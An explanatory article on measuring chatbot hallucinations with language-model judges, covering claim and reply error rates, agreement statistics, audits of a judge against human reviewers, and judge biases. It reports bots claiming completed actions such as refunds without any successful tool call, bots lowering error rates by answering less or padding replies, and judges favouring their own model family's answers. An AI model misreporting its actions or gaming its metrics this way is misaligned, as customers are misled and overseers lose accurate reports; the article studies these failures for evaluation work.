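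Errors in real replies are rarely independent. A bot that opens the wrong order may get the product, the amount and the date all wrong. If 100 replies contain ten claims each and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, independent errors would affect about 40 replies, but errors that came five to a reply would affect only 10. The shop has to measure both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies that contain an error, because it can't reliably calculate one from the other.

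The reply rate better reflects how many customers receive false information. The claim rate makes it easier to compare bots that write at different lengths, but padding can improve it. If the bot added four true details about the kettle to the reply with the cash offer, the share of supported claims would rise from 75% to 88%, and Marta might still go to a branch for cash she can't get.

### How a bot can improve its rate by answering less

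T-Tech's reply rate covers only answers, so a bot can lower it by answering less often. The company therefore also tracks how often the bot answers and how often it addresses the customer's need. The judge that checks whether the need was addressed flags irrelevant answers, unnecessary questions, ignored requests for an operator and failures to acknowledge that a customer is upset. It grades every outcome, including transfers, so a bot can't avoid being graded by declining to answer.

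The table compares four versions of the referral bot on the original 500 conversations. The last column is the share of conversations answered multiplied by the share of answers that the judge didn't flag.

| Version | Answers flagged | Conversations answered | Need addressed | Unflagged answers per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a stronger model | 19.5% | 70.5% | 78.3% | 57 |
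| Same, with flagged examples removed from training | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 52 |
| Rewarded only for supported claims | 24.8% | 77.6% | 61.8% | 58 |
| Final version | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% | 81 |

Removing flagged examples from the training data cut the hallucination rate by almost a third. But the bot also answered fewer conversations, mainly because it sent more of them back to general routing, and it gave fewer unflagged answers overall. The share of needs addressed rose slightly, so the judge that assesses needs evidently rated many of those transfers as reasonable.

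The final version did better on every measure than the version rewarded only for supported claims. Their training scores differed in several ways, including credit for coverage and for finding the right documents, and penalties for breaking rules, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most. However, the final version addressed the customer's need less often than either imitation version did. Neither the final version nor the imitation versions were better on everything, so a company choosing between them has to decide how much this weakness matters.

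Transfers to an operator need a similar check, since a transfer can be the right outcome or can pass on a request the bot should have handled. The judge in the workflow study has a separate category for appropriate transfers. Stoianov and colleagues also count searches of the knowledge base and failed runs. In early training runs, their bots almost stopped searching and began answering from memorised patterns. The researchers then added a reward for searching.

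### False claims of completed actions

"I've just sent your refund" is a claim about what the bot did, so the judge has to check it against the log of the bot's actions, not the help article. The workflow study, which the communications company Dialpad published in October 2026, included this kind of check in a large test. The researchers used a language model to extract common procedures from about 350,000 support transcripts, and selected 80 after automatic filtering and expert review. They turned these into 500 scenarios, such as rescheduling an installation visit. One model played the customer, simulated tools returned results that fitted the scenario, and 17 models took turns as the support bot. Five judges graded every conversation.

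Under the rubric, the judge records a "hallucinated action" only if the bot claims to have done something in the real world without an earlier successful tool call. A failed call doesn't count in itself, but claiming that it worked does. Announcing a transfer doesn't count either, unless the bot has a tool for transfers. Ignoring these announcements could be a problem for the shop, because a customer who reads "I'm connecting you with a colleague" will wait even if no transfer has happened. The shop could compare such messages with its record of actual transfers.

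To pass, a conversation had to meet all of these conditions:

- it ended in success, an appropriate transfer, or a correct explanation that the request was out of scope
- it scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the procedure and for respecting safeguards such as identity checks
- it contained no hallucinated action
- it passed an automatic check that the bot had called the required tools, had recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and had finished the conversation

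GPT-5.4, the best of the 17 models, passed the automatic check in 90.6% of conversations but met all the conditions in only 45.0%, averaged over the five judges. For the smaller model Ministral-8B, the figures were 86.8% and 10.8%. So a bot can call the right tools and still not meet all the conditions. The gap doesn't measure how often the bots invented actions, because a conversation could also fail if the bot skipped a step or disclosed something too early, and the study doesn't report hallucinated actions separately.

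The pass rates also depended on the judge. GPT-5.4 ranked first with all five judges, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%. Without human grades for comparison, nobody can tell which judge was most accurate.

Bots can also make false claims because they assume that an earlier step worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that was sending password notices to employees. It tried to switch from one employee's chat to another's, but the window didn't change, and it sent the second employee's message to the first. To test for such errors, the researchers froze the situation just before the risky step and asked each model for its next action. The shop could do the same with a refund tool that returns an error. If the bot then told Marta that her money was on its way, the judge should flag the claim.

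### Grading a whole conversation

The HalluDetect judge checks every turn of a conversation, because a judge that reads only the last reply will miss false statements made earlier. At each turn, it retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, summarises the conversation so far, and lists the statements that seem unsupported. It then scores each statement from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4. In one chat about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura, the judge first listed the name and location of a state commission, two phone numbers and the closing offer of help. The offer scored 1, so the judge discarded it and kept the rest.

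Anaokar and colleagues tested the judge on 115 chats between legal experts and a basic version of the chatbot, with about seven turns each. Running on GPT-4o mini, the judge found 94% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of the statements it flagged were hallucinations. For two existing detectors that treat each turn separately, that second figure was lower, at 31% and 28%, partly because they flagged polite phrases and questions. The 94% figure may be too high, because the annotators used HalluDetect to help them. One error the judge missed was a fluent but false address for an Air India office in Bangalore.

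The researchers then used the judge to compare five chatbot designs built on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A language model simulated the customer, using summaries of 30 of the expert chats.

| Design | Flagged hallucinations per turn | Chats with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.82 | 60% |
| Stricter instructions | 0.77 | 63% |
| Checks each claim before sending | 0.59 | 50% |
| Edits its draft before sending | 0.45 | 57% |
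| Splits the work between specialised roles | 0.42 | 47% |

The design that checks each claim had more hallucinations per turn than the one that edits its draft, but they appeared in fewer chats. Counting by turn and by chat gives different results, just as counting by claim and by reply does. The designs differ little in the number of chats affected, since the last column corresponds to between 14 and 19 chats out of 30. If the judge was as imprecise here as on the expert chats, nearly half of the flagged hallucinations were false alarms, and the ranking could change if some designs triggered more of them than others.

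The two measures differ more when the bot repeats an error. If the shop's bot promised Marta €60 and then repeated the promise in its next two messages, a count per turn would record three hallucinations, while a count per conversation would record only one. If the bot corrected itself in the third message instead, the conversation would still count as containing a hallucination, even though Marta left with the right amount. The shop could record separately whether the bot had corrected the error by the end.

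## How closely judges agree with human raters

A rubric can look sensible and still produce bad verdicts. To check its judge, the shop can ask people to grade some of the same answers and compare the results. The comparison is easy to misread, partly because some common statistics hide a judge's mistakes and human graders make mistakes too.

### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Suppose human raters have graded 1,000 of the shop's answers and found 50 of them wrong. Judge A flags nothing. Judge B flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 40 acceptable ones.

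| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Agreement with the raters | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 87.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Both judges agree with the raters on 950 answers, although judge A is useless. Cohen's kappa tells them apart by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

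$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The raters call 5% of the answers wrong, and judge B flags 8%. If their decisions were independent, the judge and the raters would both flag 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of answers and both pass 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%, for an expected agreement of 87.8%. Judge B's actual agreement is 95%, so its kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.59. Judge A passes every answer, so its expected agreement is 95%, the same as its actual agreement, and its kappa is zero.

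Real judges can come close to judge A. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined whether language models could replace people in finding faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. Human raters judged 5.5% of the pairs faulty by majority vote, so approving every pair would have matched the majority on 94.5% of them. A panel of language models agreed with the majority on 94.9% of pairs, and a single person agreed on only 86.9%. But the panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the single person found 47%.

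### Statistics that repeat each other

Research papers often report several agreement statistics. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and identified which of the usual statistics add information. For yes-or-no verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient always have the same value, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. They can differ on a five-point scale.

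Kappa is close to that shared number but not identical. Let *a* be the number of answers that both the judge and the raters flag, *b* the number only the judge flags, *c* the number only the raters flag, and *d* the number neither flags. With $X = (a+b)(b+d)$ and $Y = (a+c)(c+d)$,

$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{XY}} \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{ad-bc}{(X+Y)/2}$$

The two formulas differ only in how they average *X* and *Y*. They give the same result when the judge and the raters flag the same share of answers. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero, and the gap between the two results grows as the judge's flag rate moves away from the raters'.

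None of these statistics shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Judge B had 40 false alarms and 10 misses. On another sample, a judge with 10 false alarms, 40 misses and the same number of correct verdicts of each kind would have the same accuracy and kappa, but it would miss half of the wrong answers, whereas judge B missed a fifth. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing all four counts, or at least precision and recall.

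### What to do with "cannot assess"

The sample rubric lets the judge answer "cannot assess" when a record is missing, and human raters may need the same option. This complicates the comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which a judge and a human apply one criterion to 100 answers. They agree that 30 answers meet it, that 20 don't, and that they can't assess another 10. They disagree on the remaining 40. There are three common ways to score this:

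| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Answers counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave those answers out | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

Leaving out the answers that either the judge or the human declined to assess measures how well the judge does when both gave a definite verdict. A judge could improve that score by declining to assess anything difficult. Keeping the third verdict also tests whether the judge recognises missing evidence, which is why the option exists. Either way, the shop should report how often the judge declined.

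Medical tests also produce unclear results. The FDA, the US regulator, warns in its statistical guidance that discarding them will probably bias the figures. As one option, it suggests calculating the figures twice, first counting the unclear results as positive and then as negative.

### Balanced accuracy

Kappa also depends on how common wrong answers are. T-Tech's hallucination judge had a recall of 0.74, a specificity of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.378 on a sample where 69% of answers were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, the same recall and specificity would give a kappa of about 0.10.

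Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that a team choosing a judge to compare models should instead use the average of recall and specificity, which doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers. This average is 50% for judge A, 88% for judge B and 70% for T-Tech's judge.

Their argument starts from what a judge does to a difference between two bots. If a share *x* of a bot's answers is wrong, and the judge has recall *r* and specificity *s*, it will flag a share

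$$y = rx + (1-s)(1-x)$$

If a second bot's true error rate is higher by $\Delta x$, the judge's flag rate rises by

$$\Delta y = (r+s-1)\,\Delta x$$

If the judge grades both bots equally well, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $r+s-1$, called Youden's J. T-Tech's judge has a J of 0.40, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 4. Balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, is the same measure on a different scale.

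The choice of statistic can change which judge ranks higher. Collot and colleagues tested two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The kappas here are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

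The researchers consider judge C better, but its advantage is smaller than it looks because its 133 false alarms (judge D has 69) also make its flag rate noisier. By a standard approximation, the two judges would need almost the same number of answers to detect a small difference between two bots. If employees had to read every flagged answer, they would waste less time with judge D. Balanced accuracy is a good single measure of how well a judge separates wrong answers from acceptable ones, but the shop would still want recall and specificity reported separately.

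In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. The simulated judges' recall and false-alarm rates were drawn at random from 0 to 1, so many were far worse than any judge a company would consider.

Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is to measure accuracy. Their objection depends on the human labels being correct, and many of T-Tech's human labels were wrong.

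### T-Tech's judge against its reviewers

Stoianov and colleagues developed their hallucination judge over several rounds on 660 past answers with human labels. They then stopped changing its instructions and ran it on the 1,025 answers used for the earlier counts of false alarms and misses. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 291 of these answers. Only the judge flagged 107 of them, and only the reviewers flagged the other 184.

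The two sides therefore agreed on 734 answers, or 71.6%. Chance alone would have produced 54.4% agreement, which gives the published kappa of 0.378. With this sample size, kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way. A widely used scale calls kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

An answer counted as wrong here if even one reviewer flagged it, so some of the disagreement might have come from individual reviewers' mistakes. But requiring two reviewers to flag an answer raised kappa only to 0.405, and requiring three raised it to 0.434.

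The researchers then went through all 291 disagreements by hand:

| Who flagged the answer | What the audit found | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | The bot left out required information, and the reviewers missed this | 40 |
| Judge only | The bot added something unsupported but harmless | 67 |
| Reviewers only | The labelling software had garbled a currency symbol | 70 |
| Reviewers only | A real error that the judge missed | 103 |
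| Reviewers only | Other | 11 |

The study doesn't report who flagged the answers in each category, but the descriptions and totals fit only this division. According to the audit, then, none of the judge's 107 apparent false alarms was a plain mistake. The judge was right in 40 cases, and in the other 67 it applied its rubric to additions that the reviewers had no reason to object to, because they were assessing the quality of the advice. The reviewers also had fuller records, so they could accept statements that the bot's own evidence didn't support.

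The currency symbols were correct in the bot's original replies, but reviewers saw damaged text and reasonably marked it as an error. When the researchers corrected the labels for these 70 answers and the 40 omissions, leaving the judge's verdicts unchanged, kappa rose from 0.378 to 0.619. By the same counts, precision rose from 0.83 to 0.89 and recall from 0.74 to 0.83.

### Did the audit favour the judge?

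Stoianov and colleagues conclude that the original agreement figure understates what their judge can detect. This is convincing for the currency symbols, because anyone can compare the garbled text with the original reply without relying on the judge's verdict. The omissions are harder to settle, because an auditor has to decide whether the rules required the missing information in that conversation, after three reviewers have all passed the answer. If the auditor already knows that the judge flagged the omission, and why, that may influence the decision.

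Rechecking only the disagreements also inflates agreement, even if every auditor is impartial, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA advises against using it to revise a test's results, noting that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. At T-Tech, tossing a coin for each of the 291 answers would have raised kappa to about 0.69, while the audit raised it to only 0.619. The audit's increase is therefore not in itself evidence that the judge is good, and any such evidence has to come from the reasons the auditors found.

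A judge and a human rater can also agree on a wrong verdict. In a worked example from the FDA, a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 samples, but both are wrong on 7 of those.

T-Tech's researchers rechecked 124 answers that both the judge and the human reviewers had flagged, and where the judge's only objection was a broken response rule, such as leaving out required information. The reviewers had objected to the same thing in only 32. In 69, the judge had found a real violation but the reviewers had flagged a garbled currency symbol. In 18, the reviewers had flagged some other error, and in 5 their objection was unclear. So the judge and the reviewers often reached the same verdict for different reasons, which kappa counted as agreement. The researchers don't report a similar check of the other 399 answers that both flagged, or of the 211 that both passed.

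Those 69 answers make a large difference to the result. Garbled symbols were behind the human flags on 139 answers in total, 70 where the judge disagreed and 69 where it happened to agree. Removing all 139 flags, without accepting anything else from the audit, would turn the 69 agreements into disagreements. Kappa would then be 0.42:

| Treatment of the human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Left as collected | 0.38 |
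| All currency flags removed | 0.42 |
| Currency flags removed, and the judge's confirmed omissions and rule violations accepted | 0.62 |
| Harmless unsupported additions also counted as errors | 0.75 |

The study reports the first and third figures, and the other two follow from its counts. Most of the improvement depends on accepting that the judge found omissions and rule violations the reviewers had missed. This is plausible, since the reviewers were not grading against the judge's rubric. The shop could test it by having new raters grade a random sample that includes both agreements and disagreements. It would repair the currency symbols first and show the raters the judge's evidence and rubric, but not its verdicts.

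Even the favourable reading leaves 103 real errors that the judge missed, about 15% of the answers that were wrong after the corrections.

### Judges that match people

Other studies have found much closer agreement. For *Judge's Verdict*, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had three trained annotators and 54 language models compare the same 1,994 answers with reference answers and grade each one right, partly right or wrong. The annotators had to complete a pilot of 350 tasks and reach 80% accuracy before they could continue.

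The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and 27 of the 54 models did about as well or slightly better. To qualify, a model's scores had to correlate with the human average at 0.80 or more, and its average kappa had to fall within or above the normal range for the annotators. The second condition matters because correlation is unaffected by consistent harshness. In the researchers' example, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

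Newer and larger models weren't reliably better at this task. GPT-5's chat version had a correlation of 0.809 with human raters, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B had 0.879. Checking an answer against a good reference apparently doesn't require the most capable model.

### Judges that miss nine hallucinations in ten

The results were very different in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 4,418 chatbot replies to questions about mental health, of which 87 (2%) contained a hallucination. They were looking for errors such as a reply recommending "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist. As judges, GPT-4o mini caught 9.3% of the hallucinations, GPT-5 caught 15.4%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 7.6%. With so few hallucinations in the data, the differences between the models amount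 to a handful of replies. On a second, public dataset, GPT-4o mini caught only 1.6%.

The simplest explanation for the contrast with Judge's Verdict is that NVIDIA's judges were given a correct answer, while the mental-health judges were given only the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The mental-health judges therefore had to recognise false statements from memory. A judge grading a customer-support chatbot would have the same problem without Marta's order record.

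The instructions also differed. The mental-health judges gave each reply a general severity score from 1 to 10. Hussain and colleagues also had language models rate 13 narrower features, such as whether a reply invented names. A conventional classifier trained on those ratings and the judge's scores caught 67% of the hallucinations. But a classifier that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, caught 64%. The hallucinated replies in this dataset evidently differed in style from the others, so the method might do much worse on a support bot whose right and wrong answers sound alike.

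T-Tech's experience is better evidence that instructions matter. Stoianov and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions for their other judge, which checks whether the bot addressed the customer's need. They used examples where the judge had disagreed with people, and kept only the revisions that improved its results on the development answers. On 270 answers not used in the revisions, recall rose from 0.42 to 0.75 and kappa from 0.37 to 0.60. In one revision, they told the judge to flag a bot that keeps explaining a status after the customer has objected.

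The quality of the human ratings also limits how closely a judge can agree with them. Hussain and colleagues found that people had difficulty grading mental-health replies. Their 55 qualified annotators averaged an individual F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.536. The researchers had excluded the other 178 of the 233 participants for scoring below 0.2, including some whose samples contained no errors to find. Licensed mental-health providers averaged 0.426 and members of the general public 0.667, though some of these groups were very small.

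When people disagree with each other, a low kappa between them and the judge may be weak evidence that the judge is poor. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and a language model decided whether chatbots had given in to pressure to abandon a correct position. On 30 items, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.395 with each other, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, as the best judges did in the NVIDIA study, but at a kappa of about 0.40 instead of 0.80. At that level, the judge is about as unreliable as one more annotator, and 30 items are too few to establish even that firmly.

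T-Tech's judge falls between the two extremes. It had the bot's evidence and a detailed rubric but no reference answer, and the people it was compared with used different records and criteria. Its situation is the closest of the three to the shop's, but the shop can't use T-Tech's recall or kappa as estimates for its own judge, because the shop's documents, raters and bot errors will be different.

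### How many answers to label

The precision of a recall estimate depends on how many wrong answers the sample contains, which can be a small part of its total size. If 5% of the shop's answers are wrong and its judge catches roughly three quarters of them, random samples of different sizes would give results like these:

| Answers labelled | Wrong answers | Caught by the judge | 95% confidence interval for recall |
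|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 37 | 60–84% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 148 | 68–80% |

Two hundred labels would barely distinguish a good judge from a poor one at catching unacceptable answers, because only 10 of the answers are unacceptable. They would give a better estimate of specificity, which is measured on the 190 acceptable answers.

Some published minimums are much lower but serve another purpose. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. This minimum is meant for small experiments. A random sample of 15 of the shop's answers would have a 46% chance of containing no wrong answers.

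The shop can get more from its raters by using the judge's verdicts to decide which answers they read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge grades every answer and people grade a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of answers where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Judge B from the first example flagged 80 of 1,000 answers, and 40 of those answers were wrong. Raters would find those 40 by labelling only the flagged answers, which is less than a tenth of the work of reading all 1,000.

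The ten that judge B missed are among the 920 answers it passed, and a random 100 of those would contain about one. Measuring recall therefore requires labeling many passed answers. A team that labels only the flagged answers can measure its judge's precision but not its recall. If it also labels a random 100 of the others, it has to weight those results, because each of the 100 represents about nine passed answers.

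Adding reported failures to the sample would supply more wrong answers with little extra work. But customers mostly report errors they can see, and the judge may catch those more easily than plausible mistakes about policy. The FDA warns of a similar bias in medical studies that compare very healthy people with severely ill ones and leave out the difficult cases in between. The shop can use reported failures to look for weaknesses in its judge, but it should estimate the judge's recall in everyday use from ordinary conversations.

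### Choosing a small sample with other models

Another way to save labels is to choose a sample that resembles the whole set. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models as stand-ins for the human raters:

1. The judge and several other models score every answer.
2. A program calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models across the full set.
3. It draws 20 random samples of the size the team can afford to label.
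4. It picks the sample in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the full set.
5. People label that sample, and the team calculates the judge's agreement with them.

The method works if a sample that is typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues tested it on 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, news summaries and medical texts. Each set had 300 items, and the method used between 5 and 50 labels. Compared with random sampling, it reduced the average error of the agreement estimate by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

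The method had a lower average error than random selection in 83.8% of the settings, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of single trials. The second figure is more relevant to a company, which normally labels only one sample. The gains were largest with very few labels, and in single trials they had mostly disappeared by 50 labels.

The savings depend on raters' pay. In one medical case, the researchers calculate that collecting 25 fewer labels saves $1,041.67, with experts paid $500 an hour and spending five minutes on each label. At $30 an hour, the saving would be $62.50.

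A more basic problem is that the shop's judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on rare errors, while the experiments mainly covered graded scores and correlation-type measures of agreement. At a 5% error rate, a typical sample of 50 would contain two or three wrong answers, which is too few to measure recall, and choosing carefully among such samples would not fix this. The method also loses a random sample's guarantee that the estimate is right on average. Arawjo recommends random samples for this reason, and recommends keeping them separate from the examples used to tune the judge, as T-Tech did.

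### High agreement and a false improvement

A judge can agree closely with human raters and still be wrong about which bot is better. Suppose the shop's old and new bots each get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The judge never marks a correct answer as wrong, but it catches 90 of the old bot's errors and only 60 of the new bot's, perhaps because the new bot's errors sound more convincing. Across all 2,000 answers, the judge agrees with the raters 97.5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.84, which counts as "almost perfect" on the usual scale. Yet the error rate appears to fall from 9% to 6% when the judge does the grading, although it is actually 10% for both bots.

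Arawjo found this kind of problem in simulations. For many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. The risk also remained with kappa on yes-or-no scores. In one demonstration, a real judge had "substantial" agreement with people, but a researcher relying on its raw scores would have published a false finding. To catch such an error, the shop would have to label answers from both bots and calculate the judge's recall and specificity for each bot separately.

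## Biases and inconsistency in judges, and what reduces them

A judge that is slightly too strict with every bot overstates every error rate but can still rank the bots correctly. A judge does more harm if it treats two bots' replies differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as length or which model wrote them.

How much each bias matters depends on how the shop uses its judge. Support teams usually have the judge grade one reply at a time against the evidence. Researchers have more often studied side-by-side comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two replies to the same question. The shop might use this method to choose between two versions of its bot.

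| Source of error | Comparing two replies | Grading one reply against evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the replies | Affected | Not affected |
| Length | Affected | Affected, sometimes in the opposite direction |
| Preference for related models | Affected | Affected, but less |
| Leniency or strictness | Little effect | Strongly affected |
| Wording of the instructions | Affected | Affected |
| Chance variation between runs | Affected | Affected |

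### Order of presentation

Some judges favour a reply because of its position. The standard test is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the replies the second time, and check whether the judge picks the same reply.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) draws on about 541,000 judgments by 21 judge models from nine companies. One of its benchmarks was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also judged. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first reply half the time. The researchers measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of times a judge chose the first reply. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means one position wins about 69% of the time.

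Larger and newer models tended to do better, but models from the same developer could differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a bias of 0.125, far higher than the other Gemini model's. The researchers turned off or minimized the models' reasoning, so the same judges might behave differently in normal use.

The order of the replies usually affected judges more on harder questions. Swapping the replies changed the average judge's verdict on 10% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 2%.

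Older open models can be far less stable. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the order of the two replies reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of the Gemma judge's. Chance alone could not explain these rates, because a judge that ignored order and picked a given reply with probability *p* each time would reverse its verdict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%.

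Judging each pair of replies in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels a pure preference for one position. Stoianov and colleagues did this when they compared two bots' replies, counting each order as a separate vote. But swapping the order can't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. Awuni and colleagues scored a pair as a tie if the two verdicts conflicted, so more than half of their comparisons ended in ties, probably including many where one reply was better. A judge whose verdict rarely changes with the order is therefore more useful than an unstable judge whose verdicts are combined to correct for bias.

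### Length

A long answer can look thorough, so a judge may reward padding. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two replies was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they didn't hold quality constant, so if the longer replies were slightly worse on average, a judge could favour length and still show a correlation near zero. They also used only one set of instructions, and they warn against assuming that the problem has gone away.

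A more direct test of length bias is to add harmless, generic text to a reply and see how the judge's assessment changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this and measured a bias of 0.547 for the very small model Qwen3-1.7B, but only about 0.13 for much stronger models from MiniMax. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested somewhat older models for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several.

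When the judge grades one reply against the evidence, it can be more likely to wrongly flag a longer reply. Suppose the shop's judge wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, independently of each other. It then has a 4% chance of flagging a correct reply with 4 claims and an 11% chance of flagging one with 12. A bot that gives fuller answers would look less accurate even if it never made a mistake. The shop can check for this by comparing how often the judge flags short and long replies that people have judged correct.

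### Preference for related models

Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of models from the same family. Familiarity may explain this, if judges rate text more highly when it resembles what they would have written. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, the judges gave about twice as much probability to each piece of text in answers from their own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

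A judge's preference for answers from its own model family is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than other families' answers, and the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's. But the other judges also gave Qwen's answers more support and Yi's less. Comparing how different judges treated the same answers showed that the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 percentage points, the Llama judge by 3.4 and the Gemma judge by 8.4. No judge in this experiment graded its own answers. Controlling for quality with human verdicts hardly changed the estimate.

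*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar comparison for medical answers. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes cases where judges ranked their own answers.

Grading one answer at a time reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether answers met specific criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas. For criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 between the two rates would mean no self-preference.

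For instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges were more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. This ratio makes the problem look worse than it is because it compares rare mistakes, as GPT-5 got 97% of all its verdicts right.

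The researchers also used HealthBench, the medical test with thousands of criteria written by physicians. No program can check most of these criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points, while Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of other models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. A list of forbidden claims consists entirely of faults, so the shop should be particularly careful about using its bot's own model to check answers against such a list.

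Self-preference doesn't always change the outcome. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, graded answers with several judges that were also among the models tested. The choice of judge made little difference to how the models compared.

GPT-5.5 was the benchmark's judge, and it had also been used to train both of the bots T-Tech compared. One bot learned by imitating GPT-5.5, and the other learned from scores GPT-5.5 assigned, so either could have had an advantage.

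### Leniency and strictness

Stoianov and colleagues had three more models grade the same answers with the same instructions and evidence. Two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, come from other developers.

| Judge | Flagged, final bot | Flagged, bot that imitates GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.5% |

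All four judges ranked the final bot first by a statistically significant margin, so a preference specific to OpenAI's models seems unlikely to explain the ranking. But the share of the final bot's answers that were flagged ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%, depending on the judge. A company that required a rate below 5% would have released the bot if it had used Kimi K3 or DeepSeek as the judge, and blocked it if it had used either GPT model.

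Even the relative improvement depends on the judge. The final bot's hallucination rate was about two thirds of the other bot's according to the GPT judges, but one third according to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. These figures don't show which judges were right, because a high rate can come from false alarms and a low one from missed errors. The researchers compare bots only when the same judge has graded them.

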